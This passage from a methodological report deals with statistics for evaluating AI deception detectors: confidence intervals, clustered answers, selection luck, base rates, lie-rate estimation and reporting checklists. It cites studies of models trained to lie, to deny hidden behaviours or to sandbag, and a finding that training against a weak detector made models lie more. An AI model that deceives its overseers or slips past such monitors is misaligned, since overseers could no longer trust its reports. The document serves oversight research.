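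If a detector correctly classifies 90% of 200 lies and 90% of 200 honest answers, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is ½ √(0.09/200 + 0.09/200), or 0.015. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.93. If another detector scores 0.903 on a different set of the same size, the difference of 0.003 is no evidence that the second detector is better.

AUROC has no such simple formula, because every lie takes part in many comparisons. Researchers usually use the bootstrap instead. They draw 200 lies at random from the 200 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some lies appear more than once and others not at all. They do the same with the honest answers, calculate the AUROC, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap also works for recall at a 1% false positive rate. If the threshold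 comes from the honest test answers, researchers have to set it again in every resample, or the interval will be too narrow.

Sample size strongly affects the width of Bajwa and Poesio's bootstrap intervals. One probe's AUROC of 0.818 on 54 examples has an interval of 0.70 to 0.93, while another's 0.706 on 742 examples has an interval of 0.67 to 0.74. Three of their probes separated a small test set perfectly, and their intervals are 1.00 to 1.00. This is a flaw of the bootstrap method, since resampling perfectly separated answers always gives perfect separation. Even with no false alarms on 60 honest answers, the true false positive rate could be as high as 6%.

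The DeLong method calculates a standard error for AUROC without resampling. For each lie, it computes the share of honest answers that score lower, and for each honest answer, the share of lies that score higher. The mean of each set of shares is the AUROC. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set divided by the number of lies, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of honest answers. In the earlier example, with lies scoring 9 and 5 and honest answers scoring 6, 3 and 2, the shares are 1 and 2/3 for the lies, and 1/2, 1 and 1 for the honest answers. The variances are 1/18 and 1/12, so the squared standard error is 1/36 + 1/36 and the standard error is 0.24. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is then 0.83 + 1.96 × 0.24, or about 1.3, which is impossible for an AUROC, because five answers are far too few for the method.

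Readers who have only a published AUROC, *A*, and the two sample sizes can use an approximation by Hanley and McNeil:

squared standard error = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀).

### Comparing two detectors on the same answers

Two detectors usually have trouble classifying many of the same answers. If they score the same test set, such as 200 lies and 200 honest answers, researchers can compare them answer by answer, which removes much of the variation that comes from the choice of answers.

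| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 338 | 22 |
| A wrong | 8 | 32 |

Detector A is right on 90% of the answers and detector B on 86.5%, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. The paired interval for the difference is 0.8 to 6.2 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a wider interval, −1.0 to 8.0, which includes zero. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the 30 answers on which exactly one detector is right, because the other 370 don't help to decide which detector is better. A is right on 22 of the 30. If the detectors were equally good, each of these answers would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur only 1.6% of the time.

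To compare two detectors by AUROC, researchers can apply both to each bootstrap resample and record the difference in AUROC. The DeLong method also has a paired version. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) specified in advance that this version would be used to test whether probes that use several directions in the activations beat those that use one.

Published comparisons often lack such a test. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh et al., 2026) describes a text-based detector that splits the information given to the subject model into single facts and checks how the answer treats each one. On 600 answers, 47% of them deceptive, it had an AUROC of 0.935 ± 0.001, and the best competing method had 0.931 ± 0.001. The paper calls the ± figure a standard deviation. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.011, about ten times as large. The smaller figure probably measures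 how much the AUROC varies when the detector rescores the same answers, which leaves out the variation from using different answers.

A paired comparison can have a smaller standard error, which Miller gives as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B), where *r* is the correlation between the two detectors' results. The difference of 0.004 would be distinguishable from zero only if *r* exceeded 0.98. Both methods used GPT-4o, so their results are probably correlated, but a correlation that high is unlikely. On a second dataset of 47 conversations, the detector's AUROC was 0.654 and the other method's was 0.597, but the standard error of the detector's AUROC is about 0.08 even if the conversations split evenly between deceptive and honest.

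### Answers that share a prompt, a question or a judge

All these calculations assume that each answer is independent evidence, but answers that share a prompt may not be. If one prompt makes the subject model lie in a boastful style, a detector may catch nearly every lie told under that prompt and miss nearly every lie told under another. Cooney and colleagues tested prompted lying on about 5,000 answers, but these came from only 128 system prompts (64 encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lies), or about 39 answers per prompt.

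The design effect measures how much precision the sharing costs. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the detector's results on two answers under the same prompt, it is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision. The table shows the results for the 5,000 answers for different assumed values of ρ.

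| Within-prompt correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of a balanced accuracy of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 3,620 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 1,040 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 400 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 39.1 | 128 | 0.027 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 answers give no more precision than 400 independent ones. The correlation in this test set is unknown, but Miller's results suggest that 0.1 is not extreme. He calculated standard errors for three ordinary question-answering tests in which groups of questions share a passage or are translations of each other. Allowing for the groups made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large. The design-effect formula converts these increases to correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

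Researchers who have the individual results don't need to estimate ρ, because they can resample whole clusters of answers instead of single answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. For the 128 system prompts, each resample would consist of 64 honesty prompts and 64 lie prompts, drawn with replacement, along with every answer produced under each. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

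Clustering doesn't always widen the interval. Cooney and colleagues used each question twice, once with an honesty prompt and once with a lie prompt. If a question's topic raises the detector's score for both answers, the effect partly cancels when we compare lies with honest answers. Accounting for shared questions could therefore narrow the interval, though accounting for shared prompts would probably widen it.

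Collecting several answers to each question reduces uncertainty less than adding questions does. In an example from Miller, where answers are scored right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread, repeated answers can reduce the variance by at most two thirds, however many are collected. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

Answers can also share a judge. If one language model labels or scores every answer, its quirks affect them all, and according to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), collecting more answers does not reduce the error from disagreement between judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt in applications to safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected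 ones were about two to three times as large. A study that relies on a judge should therefore repeat at least part of the test with other judges and prompts. This matters less if the claim is only about one judge with one fixed prompt, but then the result doesn't extend to judges in general.

### When the unit is the subject model

An interval based on answers shows how much the accuracy might change if researchers asked the same subject models more questions. It can differ greatly from an interval based on subject models, which shows how much the average accuracy might change if they tested other models of the same kind.

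EleutherAI reports results on the Iris validation set for the follow-up probe, one of the contest organisers' baselines. Its AUROC was 0.479 on Nemotron, 0.753 on Gemma and 0.989 on Qwen, for an average of 0.740. If each result comes from 200 lies and 200 honest answers, the 95% interval based on answers is about 0.72 to 0.77. To base the interval on models, we treat the three results as a sample. Their standard deviation is 0.255, so the standard error of the average is 0.255/√3, or 0.147. With only three values, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, so it runs from 0.11 to above 1. The probe's average on these three models is therefore fairly precise, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the probe's average on other models.

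In Cooney and colleagues' results on trained lies, each error bar shows one standard error across the subject models in a group. The group trained to underperform at mathematics has only two models, so a 95% interval would extend 12.7 standard errors each way. All 13 models come from two closely related Qwen models, so even the full set is less varied than its size suggests. Testing each model on more questions would hardly narrow these intervals. Estimating the range in which the next model's result should fall requires a prediction interval rather than an interval for the average.

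### Luck from trying many variants

A standard error is valid only if researchers chose the detector before seeing its test score. Picking the best of many detectors on the test set inflates its score, just as tuning a threshold there does. Suppose researchers try 300 equally good, independent variants on the set of 200 lies and 200 honest answers, and each has a true balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a standard error of 0.015. The highest of 300 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will score about 0.94, although it is no better than the others. With ten variants, the highest score would be about 0.92.

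The effect is usually smaller in practice because real variants are rarely independent or equally good. If the errors of the 300 variants had a correlation of 0.8, the best one would look only about 0.02 better than it is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. The study repeatedly drew about 270 tasks with replacement, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500. It then scaled the result to the full set. By this estimate, the leaders' 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points too high. Assuming equally good and independent models would have given almost five points. Even so, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

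Luck can affect the choice of a probe's layer in the same way. Kumar used the bootstrap to find which layer gave the best deception probe in four Gemma 3 models. The best layer was 6 in the 34-layer model, with an interval from 1 to 32, and 26 in the 62-layer model, with an interval from 9 to 61. Someone who tries every layer on the test set and reports the highest score is therefore choosing partly by chance, which raises the reported score. The increase will be small if neighbouring layers make the same mistakes or if most layers score close to 1, as they may on Kumar's easier data.

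Bajwa and Poesio avoided the problem by choosing the layer through cross-validation on the training data. They trained on four fifths of the examples, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated until every fifth had served as the test, always keeping both examples of a pair in the same fifth. Cooney and colleagues tuned the layer and other settings of their probes on a separate set of 3,000 answers, with different questions and system prompts. The different prompts matter because a setting that happens to suit one prompt would also do well on other answers produced under it.

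EleutherAI reports that two researchers in the Aletheia's Quest contest, relying heavily on coding agents, produced and tested about 290 detector modules on 27 sets of test material in roughly a month. The team did not submit all of them to the leaderboard, and most of its submissions were meant to test specific hypotheses. But teams could submit every 30 minutes during the main phase, and each score could influence the next attempt. EleutherAI found that near the top of the scale, two submissions could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and still behave very differently on an unfamiliar kind of deception. If each of the six results behind the team's average of 0.945 came from 200 lies and 200 honest answers, the average has a standard error of about 0.005, so chance could easily produce a gap that small.

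Another team gained a lead of about 0.025 on the last day, which is harder to explain by luck. With a standard error of 0.005, the best of 50 equally good, independent attempts would gain only about 0.01 by chance. The lead may still not carry over to the hidden test sets that decide the final ranking.

EleutherAI responded by building a broader test, called the gauntlet, with 6,168 transcripts from 28 sources. These include Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues' data, a simulated insider-trading scenario and several of the team's own datasets. The transcripts cover several kinds of deception, including factual lies, false denials of knowledge, secret-keeping, deliberate underperformance and concealment by agents. A variant that did well on the leaderboard by luck, or by exploiting a quirk of the leaderboard's data, is unlikely to do well on all of these. However, the sources average only about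 220 transcripts each, so at 90% accuracy the standard error on a typical source is about 0.02. The gauntlet can therefore reveal that a probe falls below chance on one kind of lie, but not a difference of 0.01 between two good detectors.

If researchers use a broad test to choose between variants, the winner's score on that test will be somewhat too high, so they need fresh data for the final figure. If they have none, they can split the test set in half, as they would to tune a threshold, keeping answers that share a prompt or question in the same half. The final figure is then less precise, because halving the number of independent clusters makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

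## Turning accuracy into numbers of errors

The number of lies a detector will miss in use and the number of honest answers it will flag depend on its recall, its false positive rate, how many answers it checks and how many of those answers are lies.

### From rates to counts

Suppose a detector with recall *t* and false positive rate *f* checks *N* answers, and a share *b* of them are lies. Then

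lies caught = *N* × *b* × *t*

lies missed = *N* × *b* × (1 − *t*)

false alarms = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*

precision = lies caught / (lies caught + false alarms).

If a million answers include 1,000 lies and a detector flags 1% of the 999,000 honest answers, it raises 9,990 false alarms, whatever its recall. The first row of the table uses the corrected recall that Cooney and colleagues found for a probe. The second row shows a hypothetical better detector with the 96% recall originally reported.

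| Recall | False positive rate | Lies caught | Lies missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 1% | 732 | 268 | 9,990 | 6.8% |
| 96% | 1% | 960 | 40 | 9,990 | 8.8% |
| 73.2% | 0.5% | 732 | 268 | 4,995 | 12.8% |

Raising recall to 96% removes most of the missed lies but makes little difference to someone reading the flagged answers, who still finds about ten false alarms for every lie instead of 14. Halving the false positive rate brings that down to seven. The reason is clear from the ratio of lies to false alarms among the flagged answers:

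lies caught / false alarms = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *t*/*f*.

Recall can't go above 100%, so a detector that already has 73.2% can improve this ratio by at most 37% through better recall, which would give a precision of 9.1%. Lowering the false positive rate can improve the ratio without limit. For half of the flagged answers to be lies, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%, or lies would have to make up 1.35% of the answers instead of 0.1% if the rate stayed at 1%.

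### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known example of this problem is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of polygraph testing that looked mainly at security screening in US government agencies. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, all taking a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90, which it thought was more accurate than a real polygraph would be in screening. The table shows the Council's results for three thresholds, with precision and overall accuracy calculated from its counts.

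| Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% | 97% |
| 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

Accuracy rises as the test catches fewer spies. The Council also applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the first threshold, 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent suspects fail, so precision is 83%. Only the base rate differs between this group and the group containing the spies.

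A more accurate test would reduce the number of false alarms per spy caught, but a higher base rate would reduce it more. The National Research Council used the bell-curve model to calculate this number for a test that catches half the spies. If the test's AUROC is 0.80 and one person in 1,000 is a spy, it raises 232 false alarms per spy caught. Raising the AUROC to 0.90 cuts this to 70, and then testing a group in which one person in 100 is a spy cuts it to seven.

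The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on it in screening employees, and that if they used it anyway, a failed test should only prompt a detailed investigation. Doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests too, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which agencies using the polygraph did not have. When a detector flags an AI's statement as a lie, a reviewer can check it if it concerns a fact they can look up, but has nothing to check it against if the model is denying that it has a hidden goal.

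The National Research Council also warned about trusting a pass. It found a widespread belief among security officials that passing the polygraph cleared a person of suspicion, although a pass adds little to the knowledge that very few employees are spies. In the example with a million AI answers, 0.1% of all answers are lies, compared with 0.027% of those passed by the detector with 73.2% recall. A pass therefore raises the probability that an answer is honest only from 99.9% to 99.97%.

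### What a small gain is worth

Many papers report AUROC improvements of 0.01 or 0.02. Under the bell-curve formulas, raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 raises recall at a 1% false positive rate from about 30% to 37%, though these formulas can be badly wrong at strict thresholds.

| Way of stating the gain | Figure |
|---|---|
| Percentage points of recall | 6 more |
| Lies caught, relative change | 21% more |
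| Lies missed, relative change | 9% fewer |
| Per 1,000 lies | 63 more caught (367 instead of 304) |
| Per 1,000 answers, if one in 1,000 is a lie | 0.06 more caught |

The relative increase in lies caught is misleading when recall is low. A detector whose recall rises from 1% to 2% catches twice as many lies but still misses 98% of them. When recall is high, the relative reduction in missed lies can also be misleading. Raising recall from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of missed lies but catches only five more per 1,000 lies, although that could matter a great deal if a single missed lie is very harmful.

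Percentage points are most misleading for false alarms, because the false positive rate applies to so many answers. A fall from 1% to 0.5% removes 4,995 false alarms in the example above, even though it sounds trivial. Figures per thousand are easy to misread unless the writer says what the thousand refers to. The 63 extra lies caught are per 1,000 lies, so if one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the detector has to check a million answers to catch them. It is safest to give counts before and after the change, for example that among a million answers with 1,000 lies, the detector catches 367 lies instead of 304 and raises 9,990 false alarms in both cases.

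A user could also use the same improvement to reduce false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.92, a higher threshold would keep recall at 30% and lower the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.62%, which removes 38% of the false alarms. A team with too many flags to read may prefer this to catching more lies.

Gains in balanced accuracy are harder to convert into numbers of errors. A rise from 0.84 to 0.86 cuts the average of the two error rates by an eighth, from 16% to 14%, but doesn't show which rate fell. The table shows three ways this rise could happen, again for a million answers with 1,000 lies.

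| | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Lies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78% | 10% | 0.84 | 220 | 99,900 |
| Better recall | 82% | 10% | 0.86 | 180 | 99,900 |
| Fewer false alarms | 78% | 6% | 0.86 | 220 | 59,940 |
| Much better recall, more false alarms | 90% | 18% | 0.86 | 100 | 179,820 |

In the last row, balanced accuracy improves while the total number of errors rises by 80%.

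### Reviewing flags on a fixed budget

Suppose reviewers have time to read 1,000 of the million answers. The detector with 73.2% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,722. If the reviewers choose 1,000 of those at random, they will find about 68 lies. If they read the 1,000 answers with the highest scores, the bell-curve formulas predict about 390 lies, because lies make up a larger share of the highest-scoring answers. The formulas are least reliable at such high scores, so the real number could be very different. But reading the highest-scoring answers will find more lies than choosing at random as long as higher scores go with a greater chance of lying.

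Reading only the top 1,000 answers amounts to using a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of about 0.06%. These reviewers therefore can't learn much about what they will find from recall at a 1% false positive rate. They need recall at the rate set by how many answers they can read, and measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of honest answers.

*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), by the research organisation FAR AI, studies lie detectors as an aid to the human raters whose preferences shape a model during training. It focuses on both recall and the false positive rate because these matter most to a company deciding whether to deploy a model. A fixed budget for investigating flags limits the false positive rate the company can accept, and recall is the share of lies it will catch at that rate. Recall alone would not be enough, since a detector that flags every answer has a recall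 of 100%. The researchers often use 1% as an example of a low false positive rate, but say that a widely deployed model might need a much lower one.

Papers could instead report the correlation between being flagged and being a lie, also known as the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to lying. However, it depends on the base rate: for a detector with 73.2% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the correlation is 0.75 if half the answers are lies and 0.22 if one in 1,000 is. It also doesn't show how many flags reviewers will have to read, which can be calculated from recall and the false positive rate once the base rate is known.

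The formulas for counting errors assume a fixed base rate, but the base rate changes if developers train a model using the detector's flags. In FAR AI's experiments, simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, so training rewarded lies that got past the detector. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. When it caught 60% to 70%, models trained by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time. Low recall therefore let a larger share of lies through and also made the models lie more often.

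### Checking the same model many times

False alarms add up when a detector checks a model repeatedly. If an honest model answers 50 questions and each answer independently has a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. An auditor who treats any flag as evidence against the model would wrongly suspect about two honest models in five.

If the answers are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, so researchers have to test on whole sets of answers, as with the steps of an agent's run.

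The auditor can reduce these false alarms in two simple ways, but both make lies more likely to be missed. The first is to use a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of wrongly suspecting an honest model at 1% over all 50 answers, the false positive rate must be about 0.02% per answer. By the bell-curve formulas, this would lower the recall of the detector in the example from 73% to about 28%. The second is to keep the threshold and act only when the detector flags at least two of the 50 answers. The chance of wrongly suspecting an honest model then falls from 39% to 9%, but the chance of suspecting a model that lies exactly once also falls, from 84% to 31%.

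A model that lies often is easier to catch. If it tells five lies in 50 answers, even a detector with 28% recall has an 80% chance of flagging at least one, provided the results are independent. They may not be, because a detector that misses a lie about a secret will probably miss other lies about the same secret. The same problem affects repeated polygraph tests. The National Research Council judged that three tests with a lenient threshold during the 15 years that FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied would probably not have exposed him before he had done considerable damage. At 20% recall, three independent tests would have a 49% chance of catching a spy, and the chance is lower if someone who passes once tends to pass again.

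### Estimating how often a model lies

Sometimes an auditor wants to know how often a model lies rather than which answers are lies. The share of answers that the detector flags is a poor estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed lies. This flag rate equals *b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*, and solving for the base rate *b* gives

lie rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

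Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges and estimates the judges' error rates from a set of labelled answers.

Suppose a detector with 73.2% recall flags 1.5% of a model's answers. If its false positive rate is 1%, the estimated lie rate is (1.5% − 1%)/(73.2% − 1%), or 0.69%. If the false positive rate is 1.4%, the estimate is (1.5% − 1.4%)/(73.2% − 1.4%), or 0.14%. A small study is too imprecise to distinguish these cases. With ten false alarms in 1,000 honest answers, the confidence interval for the false positive rate is 0.5% to 1.8%, so the estimated lie rate could be between zero and 1.4%. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 honest answers, the range narrows to roughly 0.4%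 to 1.0%. An error in recall matters much less here. If recall were 96% instead of 73.2%, the estimate would fall only from 0.69% to 0.53%.

The same problem comes up in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. Pinterest therefore writes prompts that keep false positives as low as possible with acceptable recall. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the lie-detection example, the false positive rate is at least two thirds of the measured rate.

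The correction hardly matters when what is being measured is common and the false positives and missed cases roughly cancel. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looks for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. Its classifier, which had a recall of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%, flagged 26.1% of the skills. The corrected estimate was 26.5%.

If the flag rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to estimate how often points in different reviews of a scientific paper are similar, sets negative results to zero. It computes an interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole papers and redraws both error rates each time, so that the interval reflects uncertainty about those rates too.

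The formula is also unreliable for weak detectors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, with 5% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a flag rate of 1.5% implies that 12.5% of answers are lies. If the false positive rate is 1.4% instead, the estimate falls to 2.8%.

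Even a precise estimate of the lie rate can be wrong if either error rate differs between testing and use. Recall may well differ, because a model's real lies may be unlike the test lies. If a detector has 73.2% recall on role-played lies but only 5% on the lies a model actually tells, then with the same number of flags and a 1% false positive rate, the true lie rate in the example is 12.5% rather than 0.69%.

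*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in AI agents that carry out transactions, and flagged nothing on one dataset. The paper overstates two conclusions about such judges. It concludes that a flag rate near zero gives no information about how common defects are, but if a judge really catches 20% of defects and flags none of 1,000 independent cases, the defect rate is unlikely to be above about 2%. It also concludes that any other flag rate from such a judge is a large undercount, but a judge with low recall can overcount if its false alarms outnumber the defects it misses. The paper's warning that recall and the flag rate must refer to the same unit is sounder. Its recall figure counts kinds of defect, while its flag rate counts single turns in a conversation, so it presents its corrected figures only as an illustration. A lie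 detector's recall per conversation would be equally unsuitable for correcting a flag rate per answer.

When reviewers can tell whether a flagged answer is a lie, reading a sample of the flagged answers gives a better estimate of the lie rate. In the example with a 1.5% flag rate, 34% of the flagged answers are lies if the false positive rate is 1%, but only 7% are if it is 1.4%. In a random sample of 200 flagged answers, reviewers would find about 68 lies in the first case and 14 in the second, so they could easily tell the two cases apart. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of flagged answers that are lies, then dividing by recall, gives the lie rate without using the false positive rate. The estimate still depends on recall, which reviewers can't measure by reading flagged answers because the missed lies are among the answers that passed. Even at a lie rate of 0.69%, reviewers would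 have to read about 530 of the answers that passed to find one missed lie.

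## Reporting a study so that others can use it

Papers on deception detectors don't always give the recall and false positive rate that readers need to estimate how many errors a detector will make. Medical researchers had a similar problem with diagnostic tests, and since 2003 they have had a standard list of what to report.

### What medicine's standard covers

STARD, short for Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a list of what a study of a medical test should report. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) set out the current version, with 30 items, in *STARD 2015*. They chose items that help readers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results and whether the results apply to other patients. A test's error rates change with how patients come to the doctor and which tests they have already had. If a study compares sick patients only with healthy volunteers, the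 test may do worse in a clinic than it did in the study. A detector study has the same weakness if all its honest answers are replies to everyday requests.

The index test is the test under study, which for a detector means the scoring method and its threshold. Authors should describe it in enough detail for others to repeat it. For a probe, that includes the layer, the training data and the rule for combining token scores. Authors should also say whether they chose the threshold in advance or after exploring the data.

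The reference standard is the best available way to find out who has the disease, such as a biopsy. In lie detection, it is the evidence that the model believed its statement was false. Authors should explain why they chose their reference standard. They should also say whether the people applying it knew the index test's result, and vice versa, because a pathologist who has seen the scan may read a doubtful sample to match it. A detector can have a similar advantage without being given the label. For example, the judge that Cooney and colleagues tested reads the same reasoning that they used to confirm the lies. In AgentDecept, the language model that labels the runs can see which kind of pressure each task applies, so Zhang and colleagues do not call the labelling fully blind.

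STARD also includes a diagram of patient flow, which shows how many people entered the study, how many dropped out at each stage, and why. The equivalent for detectors is a count of excluded transcripts. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 477 tasks and got a clear verdict on 405. Seven of those 405 runs, or 1.7%, were deceptive. If all 72 runs without a clear verdict were also deceptive, the rate would be 16.6%. Readers can calculate this upper limit because the paper gives the number of clear verdicts, but it doesn't give separate counts for uncertain runs and runs with technical faults. Exclusions can also inflate a detector's accuracy, since transcripts that are hard to label are probably hard to classify.

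*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD to AI. It has 18 new or modified items and covers medical tests that use AI, but several items suit deception detectors well. Under its checklist, authors should report who labelled the data and how experienced they were, and how any external test set differs from the training data. They should also say whether the condition, which for a detector is lying, has the same base rate in the data as it would in use.

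Publishing a checklist has only a modest effect. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that articles reported an average of 1.4 more items after the first version of STARD. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Enforcement may help more. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares articles in *Radiology* from 2015 with articles from 2019, after the journal had made STARD compulsory. The share that described how they sampled patients rose from 56% to 93%. The comparison covers only 66 articles, and reporting may have been improving anyway.

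### A one-page table

Researchers could report the most important items for a deception detector in a table near the start of the paper, where readers would easily notice an empty cell.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Definition of a lie, and the share of labels an audit found wrong | Wrong labels usually pull scores towards chance |
| Subject models, with versions | Accuracy may differ greatly on another model |
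| Kinds of lie, with a count for each | An average can hide a kind that the detector misses |
| Numbers of lies and honest answers collected, excluded and tested | Exclusions can remove the hardest cases |
| The four counts at the stated threshold | They give the recall, false positive rate and precision |
| AUROC | It shows how well the scores rank answers at any threshold |
| Recall at a stated false positive rate, with the unit | Users can tolerate only so many false alarms |
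| Calibration set, with its source, size and target rate | A threshold may not carry over to other material |
| Best text-only baseline on the same answers | It shows whether access to activations helped |
| 95% interval and its unit | Intervals over answers and over models can differ greatly |
| Number of variants tried, and on which data | The best of many variants looks better than it is |

A study with several detectors or groups of subject models needs a column for each.

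### Two completed examples

The next table applies this to two studies. The first column covers the probe that Cooney and colleagues apply after asking the model whether it lied, as tested on trained lies. The second covers the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect agents' explicit false claims.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and label audit | Statement the model believes to be false when it makes it; label error rate not given | Explicit claim that the record of the run contradicts; label error rate not given |
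| Subject models | 13 fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models | Gemini, version not given |
| Kinds of lie | Denials of seven hidden behaviours; number of lies for each not given | Explicit false claims, 37 runs |
| Lies and honest answers | 448 questions; number of answers left after filtering not given | 37 and 295 runs; method of selection not given |
| Four counts | Not given | 21 lying runs flagged and 16 missed at the 2% threshold; honest runs flagged and passed not given |
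| AUROC | 0.75 (median) | 0.979 |
| Recall at a stated false positive rate | Recall shown in a bar chart; false positive rate on test answers not given | 56.8% when 2% of neutral turns are flagged; false positive rate per run not given |
| Calibration set | Answers to Alpaca instructions, 1% flagged; size not given | Neutral turns; source and number not given |
| Best text-only baseline | Judge that reads the reasoning, balanced accuracy 0.82 (probe 0.65); judge without the reasoning not given | Not given |
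| Interval and unit | One standard error across subject models, in a bar chart | Not given |
| Variants tried | Three wordings of the question; number of layers and settings searched not given | Not given |

Readers can partly fill some of these gaps. Cooney and colleagues plot both recall and balanced accuracy for each group of models, and the definition of balanced accuracy rearranges to

false positive rate = recall + 1 − 2 × (balanced accuracy).

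If the bars showed a recall of 0.40 and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the false positive rate would be 0.10. This calculation works if the bars are means, but misreading each bar by 0.01 can change the result by 0.03, three times the 1% that the threshold was supposed to flag. The four counts would have given the exact rate.

Cooney and colleagues also compared the three wordings on the same prompted lies they used to report the probe's accuracy. The chosen wording had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.79 for each of the others, so choosing it can have raised that figure only slightly. They don't describe using the trained lies to choose the wording.

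The AgentDecept paper has a more serious gap, because it doesn't say how it divided the runs between training and testing. Zhang and colleagues also tested a combined detector that adds probes for concealment and for evasive wording. Only two of the 39 deceptive runs in its test set lacked an explicit false claim. Across the benchmark, 34 of the 185 deceptive Gemini runs with an agreed type (18%) were cases of concealment or evasion, so the test set is unlikely to be a random sample. The researchers may have used most of the rarer cases for training. Two cases are far too few to show whether the detector can find concealment. At the 5% threshold, the combined detector also caught only 29 of its 39 deceptive runs, while the probe for false claims alone caught all 37 in its own test set. This is probably because three probes raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a stricter threshold.

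The same paper has no text-only baseline, so a company that wants to monitor its agents can't tell whether to use a probe or a judge. If a judge had an AUROC of 0.80 on the same 332 runs, the probe would be a large improvement. If the judge reached 0.98, the probe's main advantage would be that it might cost less to run. The judge could plausibly score that high, because a language model produced the labels by reading these transcripts. The baseline would be easy to add, because the researchers already run the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and could ask it whether the agent's report was false. Both methods would then use the same model and text.

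### Releasing the score of every answer

Many of these gaps would matter less if researchers released a file with one row per answer. Each row would give the label, every detector's score, and codes for the subject model, the question and the prompt. The file would also include the calibration answers and the thresholds. Readers could then count true and false positives and negatives at any threshold, calculate AUROC and recall at any false positive rate, compare two detectors answer by answer, and compute confidence intervals that account for answers sharing a prompt.

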